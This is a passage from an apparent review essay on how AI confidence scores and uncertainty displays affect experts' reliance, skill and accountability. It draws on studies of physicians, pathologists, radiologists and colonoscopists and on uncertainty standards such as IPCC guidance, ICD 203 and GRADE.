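The 7.6 points are also an average over cases with right and wrong advice. A red light helps when the recommendation is wrong but could make a physician reject a right one, and we can't tell from the average how often each happened. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different groups of physicians, so we can't compare this result with the 14.0 points from the earlier trial and conclude that the signals recovered half the loss.

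### Experts who ignore good advice

The physicians in Pakistan could read a written recommendation before settling on a diagnosis. In two larger studies, experts formed an opinion and then saw only a brief result from the software. Neither study involved a language model, and under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance in both.

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. The physicians read descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection and estimated the chance of infection. They then saw a positive or negative result and estimated the chance again. The result came from a dipstick, a common urine test, for some physicians and from a hypothetical AI tool that analysed the patient's records for others.

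The physicians learned that the result would be positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones. These figures were the same for the dipstick and the AI, so the physicians should have changed their estimates equally. They changed them by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, but by only 10.9 after an AI result.

The average combines two kinds of response. About 34% of physicians largely ignored the AI tool, changing their estimates by less than three points in most cases. Only 7% ignored the dipstick to the same extent. Physicians who ignored the tool were more likely to express scepticism about it or concern about its lack of transparency. They don't seem to have ignored it because they considered its stated accuracy low, since before the experiment the physicians had believed that dipsticks were slightly less accurate than that.

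Even physicians who used the AI tool had trouble with its accuracy figures. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of infection by a factor that depends on the result:

positive result: 0.80 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 2

negative result: (1 − 0.80) ÷ 0.60 = 1/3

A physician who starts at 50% should therefore move to 67% after a positive result and to 25% after a negative one, so the negative result should change her estimate more. Physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick, which they knew from practice, but treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative. They reacted about the right amount to positive AI results but too little to negative ones, so they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

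In another part of the survey, physicians saw both results together. Some learned that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick result added little or nothing. They still changed their estimates almost as much as physicians who believed the two results were independent. A doctor could make the same mistake with a chatbot's confidence score. If she describes a patient's symptoms to the chatbot and it gives 80% confidence in the diagnosis she already suspected, that score largely reflects the evidence she used herself, so it is weaker confirmation than an independent test would be.

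The Danish tool had a fixed accuracy and gave no confidence score for individual patients. Huang and colleagues chose simple positive and negative results partly because Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that intermediate risk scores from AI can make decisions worse.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant, using a slider from 0 to 100. For each image, the dermatologists then saw a percentage from simulated AI software, such as "83% malignant", and could move the slider. They knew that the software was about 80% accurate, and it was right in 19 of the 24 cases.

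The dermatologists rarely accepted a correction. They switched to right advice 10% of the time (RAIR, 139 of 1,384 decisions) and resisted wrong advice 86% of the time (RSR, 487 of 569). Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, whereas copying the software every time would have given 79%.

The confidence scores could not have helped the dermatologists choose which advice to follow, because the researchers set each score at random between 75% and 85%, whether the software's answer was right or wrong. The scores were still nearly calibrated overall, since they averaged about 80% and the advice was right 79% of the time. The dermatologists were therefore right to ignore differences between the scores, but they should have given the advice more weight. When only the dermatologist or only the software was right at first, it was the software 71% of the time.

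Two features of the design may have made the dermatologists look more stubborn and more vigilant than they were. The researchers counted slider positions from 41 to 60 as wrong, so some dermatologists who moved towards the right answer but didn't pass the cut-off got no credit. The average weight of advice was only about 0.1, however, so most moves were small. The researchers also chose which lesions the software would get wrong without regard to difficulty. Some were probably obvious lesions that a real system would have classified correctly, which would make the wrong advice easier to resist.

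More experienced dermatologists relied on the advice slightly less. Dermatologists who trusted the software more accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong, so greater trust did not make them better at telling which advice was right.

By contrast, physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had a RAIR of 64% when a language model gave them answers with cited passages. Written reasons may persuade experts when a percentage alone does not. But the physicians were answering exam questions, while the dermatologists were reading images, which they do every day, so we can't tell from these studies what caused the difference.

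Showing experts a system's uncertainty can also make them trust it more. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine physicians review 30 MRI scans on which software had outlined the diseased area. For half the scans, a coloured map showed where the outline was uncertain. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most among the least experienced physicians, but there were only three of them.

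Greater trust and faster review are improvements only if physicians still catch the errors. The map highlighted the faulty area in four of the five scans where the software had clearly failed, but the published results don't show how often physicians noticed or corrected those failures. Among the researchers' 50 test scans, about one in ten of those with low uncertainty still had an unreliable outline, so a physician who hurries through such scans may miss some errors.

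The table shows how few of these results concern confidence scores from language models.

| Professionals | Source of the advice | Information about its reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 72 physicians in Pakistan | Language model | General accuracy, plus a rating and colour for each case |
| 44 physicians in Pakistan | Language model | None |
| 372 physicians in Denmark | Hypothetical prediction tool | Fixed accuracy figures |
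| 223 dermatologists | Simulated image software | General accuracy, plus a random percentage for each case |
| 9 physicians reading MRI scans | Image software | Map of uncertain areas, with no overall score |

### Do results from the public apply to experts?

The effect of a persuasive score depends on whether the person or the system is more accurate. Suppose that raising a chatbot's confidence scores makes someone adopt an extra share d of its advice, and that d is the same for right and wrong advice. Let a be the share of the advice that is right and h the share of the person's own first answers that are right. Then

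change in accuracy = d × (a − h)

This is because the extra switching corrects errors when only the advice is right and introduces them when only the person is right. Cases where both are right count equally towards a and h, so they cancel out.

The dermatologists were right 64% of the time, and the advice they received was right 79% of the time. Adopting an extra 20% of the advice would have raised their accuracy by 3 points, even if they had chosen it at random. For a specialist who is right 95% of the time and receives advice that is right 85% of the time, the same change would lower accuracy by 2 points. An inflated score could therefore help people who are less accurate than the system and harm those who are more accurate. This may partly explain a 2022 result by Vodrahalli and colleagues, cited by Fregosi and colleagues, in which overstating an AI system's confidence sometimes improved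 people's decisions.

Assuming that d is the same for right and wrong advice makes inflated scores look better than they are. When Li and colleagues raised the average score from 70% to 80%, people adopted more advice but gained less from it. This is probably because people already accept most advice with high scores, so inflation mainly leads them to accept more doubtful advice, which is wrong more often.

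A low score is probably more useful to experts than to the public. Unlike most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study, a pharmacist who sees a low score can replace the doubtful answer by working out the dose herself or looking it up. However, experts may also discount high scores, as many of the Danish physicians discounted the AI tool despite its stated accuracy. Professionals may therefore be less likely than the public to follow high scores. No experiment described here measured how professionals respond to high and low scores for the same answers from a language model.

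These experiments also covered few professions, and none tested lawyers, translators or financial analysts. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the code most likely to need editing helped programmers finish tasks faster, but highlighting parts of an answer is different from showing one score for the whole answer.

Results from physicians may not transfer to programmers or lawyers, because the time needed to check an answer differs. A programmer can often run a test within seconds and may pay little attention to a confidence score. A lawyer who asks whether an argument will succeed may have to wait months for a court to decide, and so has more reason to rely on the score.

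## What professionals may lose

Delacroix and colleagues predict an erosion of expertise, which would involve several separate losses. Some are much better documented than others, and little of the evidence involves confidence scores.

### The reason for the doubt

A colleague who doubts a dose can usually explain why, but a score of 70% comes without a reason the pharmacist could check. If she asked a kidney specialist about the cefepime, he might answer that 2 g every 12 hours looks high unless the patient starts dialysis tomorrow. She could then phone the ward and ask about dialysis.

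A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) complained that AI software "will never say that it doesn't know". A low confidence score would at least signal doubt.

In one study, professionals saw a percentage in cases where the reason for doubt was visible. For *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists diagnosed 115 throat biopsies twice, at least two weeks apart, once alone and once with image software. The software gave a diagnosis, a confidence percentage, a "high" or "low" label and a map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis. It helped overall. Of the 312 readings of cancerous slides in each round, the pathologists missed the cancer in 54 when working alone and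 in 35 with the software.

In 19 of those 35 readings, which involved the same six slides, the software had also missed the cancer. It had labelled its confidence as low on all six slides. In five of the readings, the pathologist had found the cancer when working alone. Less experienced pathologists made the more serious errors, accepting a diagnosis of normal or only mildly abnormal tissue.

The six slides were hard for reasons a colleague could have pointed out, such as crushed tissue, a slanting cut or a cancer under a normal surface. The researchers did not test whether stating the reason would have helped. A pathologist's diagnosis can also change between two readings without any software, but a low percentage was clearly not always enough to make people trust their own judgment.

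The percentage was also easy to misread. It measured the gap between the model's two most probable diagnoses, so probabilities of 50% and 40% would give a confidence score of 10%. A pathologist who took the 10% as the chance of a correct diagnosis would have been far too pessimistic.

Colleagues' doubts can also be unreliable. In a 2013 study led by Ashley Meyer, 118 physicians diagnosed written cases and rated their confidence. They got about 55% of the easier cases right and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Language models show the same hard-easy effect. Weather forecasters, who learn every day whether they were right, are much better calibrated.

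People can also interpret the same words of confidence differently. In 1951, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by "serious possibility", a phrase they had all approved for a report. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A pharmacist could be just as unsure what a specialist means by calling a dose "likely fine". With a percentage, they would at least both have the same number.

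Still, a reason is easier to test in a single case than a score is. A hospital has to check many answers to find out whether a score of 70% is accurate, but the pharmacist can find out about the dialysis with one phone call. Even a badly calibrated colleague can tell her the right thing to check.

### Attention to other readings

Delacroix and colleagues argue that putting a number on doubt directs attention to particular variables, while open-ended doubt broadens perception, citing the philosopher Iris Murdoch. In their case of possible domestic abuse, probabilities for various illnesses could keep the physician focused on illness. They would prefer a message that the pattern of visits "warrants attention to family dynamics alongside medical symptoms". They did not compare the two displays, so they have argued, but not shown, that confidence scores narrow attention in this way.

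The closest measurements concern where people look. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers without prompts and 39% with them. They also fixed their eyes on these images less often and for less time when the AI had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, and searching an image is a different task from considering another interpretation of a patient's story.

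Whether a number narrows attention probably depends on what it describes. A physician who sees "irritable bowel syndrome, 80%" might stop looking further, but one who had thought only of illness could start to consider abuse after seeing "abuse, 30%."

AI support can also free time for difficult cases. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading work and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The trial tested AI-supported reading as a whole, so it doesn't show how much a confidence score would contribute. It also doesn't show how radiologists used the time they saved.

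### Skill that people fail to use

Professionals can perform badly with AI without having lost any skill. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

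| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns show readings made with suggestions, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones harming. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI system.

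The radiologists saw no confidence scores. Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output to reduce the bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America. However, the French pathologists sometimes followed wrong diagnoses even when the score was low.

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Skill therefore seems to protect against bad advice to some extent, so losing it would matter even in a hospital where the AI never goes offline.

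### Skill that fades or never develops

*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* distinguishes deskilling, in which an experienced physician's unaided reasoning gradually declines, from "never-skilling", in which a trainee fails to develop it. The proposed mechanism is that people who let a system do part of their work practise that part less.

The main evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

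The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The patients also differed, but by Zhou's figures the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas.

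*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that other measures did not decline significantly, which would be hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But one of those measures, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about 20% weakens the objection because it nearly matches the proportional fall in the detection rate, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter more to patients, did not change.

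Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms.

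| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| When researchers measured unaided work | While AI was in use for other patients | After removing the AI | While AI was in use in other rooms |
| What they counted | Colonoscopies with an adenoma | Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Colonoscopies with an adenoma |
| Result without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% before, 30.0% after | No decline over three years |

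Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. The Japanese result doesn't fit this explanation well, because doctors there used AI throughout. But Pedersen and colleagues also point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice. This improvement could hide a loss of skill.

The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a smaller effect. For the six experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval is compatible with a detection rate of about 23% to 31% after AI, compared with 28.3% before. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses, and given the later results, lasting deskilling remains possible but unproven.

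Even a real decline in a skill might not be a net loss. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose that if AI reliably spots growths, doctors may shift their skill to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to remove. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

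The evidence on language models comes mainly from learners. In *Brainrot* (2026), 52 novice software engineers worked with or without AI help. Those with help later showed weaker conceptual understanding and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people lost access to AI partway through a series of reading problems. They then solved 76% of the remaining problems and skipped more of them than people who had never had AI, who solved 89%. They had used the AI only briefly, so the result may reflect reduced effort more than lost ability.

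How people use AI help also matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI harmed students' later unaided work, while a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) similarly concludes that what matters is whether the help replaces people's thinking or keeps them engaged.

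A department that measures only assisted work could easily miss a loss of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's performance with AI overstated how well they would later do alone. People chose whether to ask for help, so the study can't show that the help itself made them worse.

None of these studies used confidence scores, which could change the cases on which professionals practise their judgment. The pharmacist who accepted the 600 answers marked 90% and checked the 400 marked 70% would still practise, but only on answers the chatbot had marked as more doubtful. That might sharpen her judgment on hard cases, or she might gradually lose her sense of what an ordinary dose looks like. Establishing either effect would take a long study.

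### The conversation within a profession

Many professional norms are unwritten. Teachers work out what counts as a fair interpretation of a novel partly by disagreeing about particular essays. Delacroix and colleagues worry, though they offer no measurements, that AI systems favouring quantifiable doubt will make such norms rigid, because professionals will have fewer of the conversations in which the norms develop.

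The French pathology study shows how the opportunities might shrink. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, average agreement between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.62 without the software to 0.74 with it. Patients benefit when a diagnosis depends less on who reads the slide. But pathologists will also agree if they all follow the same mistaken prediction, and then they have no disagreement to discuss. The pathologists worked separately, so the study can't show how the software would affect their discussions.

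*Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) summarises a field study in which researchers conducted 110 interviews and observed work at two American regional planning organisations. Both used UrbanSim, a program that simulates how an area will develop over 20 years. At one, given the name Ocean, planners presented UrbanSim's forecasts to the public in great detail and with 3D graphics. People began to treat the forecasts as the actual future, and the planners lost influence. At the other, Mountain, planners limited the detail, used traditional charts and kept the uncertainty visible, and they remained important to the decisions.

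The two organisations may have differed in other ways, and the study concerns planners' authority with the public more than the norms they share with each other. It also only partly supports Delacroix and colleagues, because Ocean's forecasts looked too certain and a percentage that accurately conveyed their uncertainty might have helped.

Numbers can also be part of professional judgment. The school describes transport nurses who help arrange transfers of critically ill children and summarise each child's condition in numbers, taking care over how much uncertainty they convey. Teachers have long given numerical marks and still argue about them. A high confidence score for a mark that a teacher thinks is wrong might even start an argument.

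### Accounting for a decision

A patient, client or court may ask a professional to explain a decision long after making it. According to Sánchez, physicians may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow an AI system's wrong recommendation, and for disregarding information if they reject a right one. In a 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites, Sokol writes that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to have a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation beyond the fact that the system made it, and to record that reason.

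By this standard, "the chatbot was 90% confident" would not justify the cefepime dose. If the patient suffered nerve damage, her family would want to know why she received 4 g a day when her kidneys had failed, and the explanation would have to be about her kidneys, her infection and the dosing literature. Koshmanova and colleagues found that patients want an identifiable person to answer for such decisions. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." Physicians in the study worried about being responsible for systems whose results they could not inspect or change.

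A score with a good record could still justify a decision not to check. Suppose the hospital had tested 400 routine answers with the same score and found 396 right. A pharmacist could cite that record, and a court could examine it more easily than a pharmacist's claim that she relied on experience. But the record would justify a policy for a group of answers. A patient harmed by one of the four wrong answers could accept that the policy was sensible and still ask why nobody had checked her dose.

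The evidence here consists of interviews and legal opinion about AI in general, and includes no test of how well professionals can defend decisions they based on a score.

### An essay with a confidence score

An invented case makes the losses easier to separate. A literature teacher has 30 essays to mark, and each takes her 15 minutes. An AI system gives each essay a mark out of 20 and a confidence score. The score estimates the probability that the mark is within one point of the average a panel of teachers would give. The school has tested the scores on several hundred essays and found them calibrated.

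The system gives 20 of the marks a score of 90% and the other ten a score of 60%. The teacher accepts the 20 and marks the ten herself. This takes two and a half hours instead of seven and a half, and she can expect about two of the accepted marks to be more than one point out.

One accepted essay argues that the heroine's silence in church expresses defiance rather than devotion. The system gave it 14 with 90% confidence, and the panel's average would also be 14. But half the panel would give it 11 because it ignores the religious tradition behind the novel, and half would give it 17 because the reading is original and well argued. The mark is right by the school's definition, although no teacher on the panel would give it.

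The school still gets much of what it needs from marking. The system can catch spelling mistakes and misquotations, and the student's mark doesn't depend on which teacher reads the essay. A mark of 14 may even be a fair compromise. The teacher has also gained five hours, and her students might learn more if she spent that time discussing their drafts with them than they would from her marking.

But she doesn't know that the essay would divide her colleagues, because the 90% describes how well the system predicts their average. She has no reason to ask whether defiance is a legitimate reading. She also won't bring the essay to the next department meeting, where it might have led the teachers to discuss how much an interpretation must respect a novel's tradition.

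A teacher who reads only a third of her students' essays for ten years may gradually lose her sense of what they typically write, and a new teacher who starts this way may never develop that sense. The colonoscopy studies and the experiments with learners make this plausible, but they don't show that it would happen to teachers.

If the student asks why he lost six marks, the confidence score will not help her answer. She can still spend 15 minutes reading the essay and explain the mark properly, and she may find she would have given it 17. A student who doesn't ask will keep the 14 and never learn that half the panel would have admired his argument.

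## Signals that say more than one percentage

A 90% confidence score for an essay or a dose doesn't show which part is doubtful, why it is doubtful, or how much evidence supports the number. Researchers have tested displays that add some of this information, and some professions had ways to express it long before chatbots. The experiments show that these additions change how people use an answer, but there is much less evidence that they help people catch more errors.

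### Doubt about a step or a word

A chatbot's answer to a medical question can contain several sound facts and one wrong one. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show people which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. None worked in medicine, and most had a degree. Each question came with a fixed answer from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and half the answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could follow links in the answer or search the web.

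A quarter of the participants saw no sign of doubt. The others saw one of three displays:

- a bar with one percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage
- the answer with doubtful words shaded red

| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
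| No sign of doubt | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading for each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. No other display changed agreement by more than chance could explain, and none reliably changed accuracy. With shading, agreement rose by about six points whether the model was right or wrong, and because half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If a chatbot were right nine times in ten and people responded the same way, shading would raise accuracy by nearly five points (0.9 × 5.9 − 0.1 × 5.6), but people would still accept more of the wrong answers than they would without it.

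People checked less when they saw the step-by-step diagram. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no indication of uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The exact rates are doubtful because one of the paper's intervals for link clicks runs past 100%, but people who saw the diagram were also more likely to say they had relied on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the scores as a check in their own right, which would mean they were using the model to check itself.

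Less checking did no measurable harm in this experiment, probably because checking seldom helped. The questions were hard, and one participant who reported checking answers carefully still got half of them wrong. A pharmacist can check a dose far more effectively by opening a drug reference, so she loses more if a detailed display leads her to skip that check.

The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The shading came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from percentages the model wrote, and a diagram looks more like an argument than a bar does. The experiment therefore compares three realistic designs and can't show that detail alone caused the differences in results.

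### The cause of the doubt

A display can also show why a prediction is uncertain. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) tested this in *More Than Confidence Scores* with 240 people who predicted health insurance costs with help from an AI system. Participants relied less on predictions that came with a statement of uncertainty, whether the stated cause was randomness in the data or gaps in what the model had learned. Their reliance fell more when the stated cause was randomness.

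People arguably have more reason to depart from a model's prediction when its uncertainty comes from missing knowledge than when it comes from chance. Suppose a model predicts that a customer's care will cost $3,000 next year. If the uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether she has an accident, someone who replaces the prediction with a guess will usually do no better. If the model has data on few people with her rare illness, a nurse who knows the illness might well improve on the prediction. This argument assumes that the two predictions are equally uncertain. Measuring reliance alone also doesn't show whether anyone's estimates became more accurate.

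Participants may have taken "random" to mean that the prediction itself was arbitrary. They might be less likely to misread a message that named the next step, such as "ask someone who knows this illness" or "nobody can predict this, so budget for a range".

### Results on similar cases

The pharmacy chatbot's 70% score was calibrated overall, but only 100 of the 200 paediatric doses with that score were right. A paediatric pharmacist would be better off seeing those results beside the answer. This counters grouping loss by replacing the average over all cases with the average over cases like hers.

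In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing people a program's accuracy on similar cases. They asked 272 members of the public to judge whether 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had advice from a prediction program, not a language model, that was right 80% of the time. To identify similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree, which uses a branching series of simple questions, to group people by how often the program misjudged them. One set of participants saw messages based on these groups, such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

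| What participants saw | Judgments right |
|---|---|
| No advice | 78.0% |
| Advice alone | 79.0% |
| Advice and the program's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and a confidence score for the case | 82.5% |
| Advice and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Stating the program's overall accuracy made almost no difference. Participants who saw a confidence score or the results on similar cases did significantly better than those without advice, and slightly better than if they had copied the program every time. The benefit was small, though. Participants who saw the results on similar cases made one more correct judgment in 40 than those who saw the advice alone.

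*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to recommend that medical software show physicians its results on similar cases. Its abstract describes this signal as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but omits that an ordinary confidence score helped about as much. In the original experiment, the researchers deliberately chose half of the program's errors from cases where both signals were misleadingly high. People who saw either signal followed this wrong advice more often than people who saw the advice alone. Those who saw results on similar cases followed it slightly less often than those who saw confidence scores, but the difference could be due to chance.

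The experiment also had little chance of showing that one signal was better, because Behzad and colleagues picked cases in which the confidence score and the accuracy on similar cases were either both above 80% or both below it. Accuracy on similar cases should help most when it conflicts with the confidence score, as it does for the paediatric doses, so its main advantage remains untested.

Someone also has to decide which cases count as similar. When the researchers tested their decision tree on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, it classified only 66% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A hospital could group doses by age, kidney function and drug, but it might then have very few checked answers for an unusual patient.

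### Answering "not enough information"

Sometimes a model should not settle on an answer. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four open models to detect when a patient's notes don't contain enough evidence for a firm diagnosis. They call the resulting models ConfiDx.

The researchers started from official diagnostic criteria, which list the evidence a doctor needs for each disease. They removed some of this evidence from half of a large set of hospital notes. They then trained the models to label those notes "insufficient information" and to name what was missing. In one example, ConfiDx diagnosed acute liver failure but flagged that the notes did not rule out earlier cirrhosis. A doctor can act on that flag immediately by checking the patient's history.

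| Test | Incomplete notes recognised | Missing evidence named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital and diseases as in training | 59–66% | 21–25% |
| New diseases | 47% on average | 14–19% |
| Another hospital | 50% on average | 16% on average |

Before training, the best of these models recognised only 6% of the incomplete notes, so the training clearly worked. But ConfiDx did worse on new diseases and at another hospital, and even in the easiest test it usually failed to name the missing evidence.

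False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice than in the tests. The best results on familiar diseases imply that about 77% of the warnings were right, but half of the test notes were incomplete by design. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of American primary care in which 13.6% of consultations had missing information. If ConfiDx kept the same error rates there, it would flag about 90 of the 136 incomplete notes in every thousand, along with about 170 of the 864 complete ones. Only about one warning in three would be right, so doctors might start to ignore them.

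ConfiDx also recognised missing evidence more accurately than five much larger models, scoring 80% to 90% against 45% to 65%. That test used only 20 published case reports, so each case changed a score by five percentage points, and newer models have since replaced the ones it beat, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The value of doubt* that the approach makes language models more useful in the clinic. That is a prediction, because the clinicians in the study graded the explanations but did not use them to treat patients.

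A yes-or-no warning also doesn't show how close the decision was. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) instead treats "not enough information" as a possible answer with its own probability. The method adds up the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%. Rewording the prompt might change these to 20% and 40%, but the total for an urgent response would still be 60%. The method then recalibrates the totals on cases with known answers.

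Dixon used 200 short market reports to compare these probabilities with percentages that the same model wrote. Each report had four possible readings: investors were seeking risk, they were avoiding it, they were mixed, or the evidence was too unclear to tell. The probabilities derived from wording pointed to the right reading 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the written percentages. The 95% confidence interval for this 7-point difference runs from 1 to 13 points. The derived probabilities also had the better Brier score.

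In separate simulations, where Dixon knew the exact probabilities, the spread of the model's raw wording was almost unrelated to the true uncertainty until he recalibrated it. Most paraphrases of the prompt made little difference, but moving the evidence ahead of the definitions noticeably changed the results in roughly a fifth to a third of cases. The method also needs token probabilities, which most chatbots don't provide. It needs a fixed list of possible answers too, so it would suit a triage desk better than an open conversation about a patient.

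### How likely, and on what evidence

A score of 50% can rest on plenty of evidence or be little more than a guess. Several professions distinguish these cases by rating the likelihood of an outcome and the quality of the evidence on separate scales.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has one of the most explicit systems for expressing uncertainty. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines seven terms for likelihood, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Report authors separately rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", based on how strong and consistent the evidence is. They must also explain how they reached the rating.

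The guidance bars authors from writing "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%, when they don't know. They normally give a probability only if their confidence in it is high or very high. When the evidence is too weak even for a confidence rating, they give no probability and describe the evidence in words such as "limited evidence, low agreement". Under the same rule, a chatbot would normally show a percentage only when there was good reason to be confident in it.

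American intelligence analysts follow a similar standard, ICD 203, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) as *Analytic Standards* (2015). It sets seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Analysts can also state their confidence in the basis for a judgment, but not in the same sentence as its likelihood. They should explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what new information would change it. The director last approved the standards in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

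ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, so a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but not to a climate scientist. A chatbot that used such words would have to define them as its reader's profession does.

Many medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE. A panel estimates a treatment's effect, for example 20 fewer infections per 1,000 patients, and rates its certainty in that estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start as high-certainty evidence, and the panel lowers the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision or conflicting results. It then decides separately whether its recommendation is strong or weak, which also depends on costs and on what patients value. This last step would matter for a question such as whether to document suspected abuse, which depends on values as well as facts.

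Readers may not understand separate scales for likelihood and confidence. In a critique written around 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) found that agencies disagreed about what confidence levels meant, that senior readers confused them with likelihood, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Repeated revisions of the guidance had not shown that the levels gave accurate insight into uncertainty. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency had tried using percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, but it dropped the experiment.

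Probability and confidence also depend on each other. The National Intelligence University points out that it makes no sense to write that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgment. Anyone with such weak evidence should have given a less extreme probability.

### The cefepime answer in two parts

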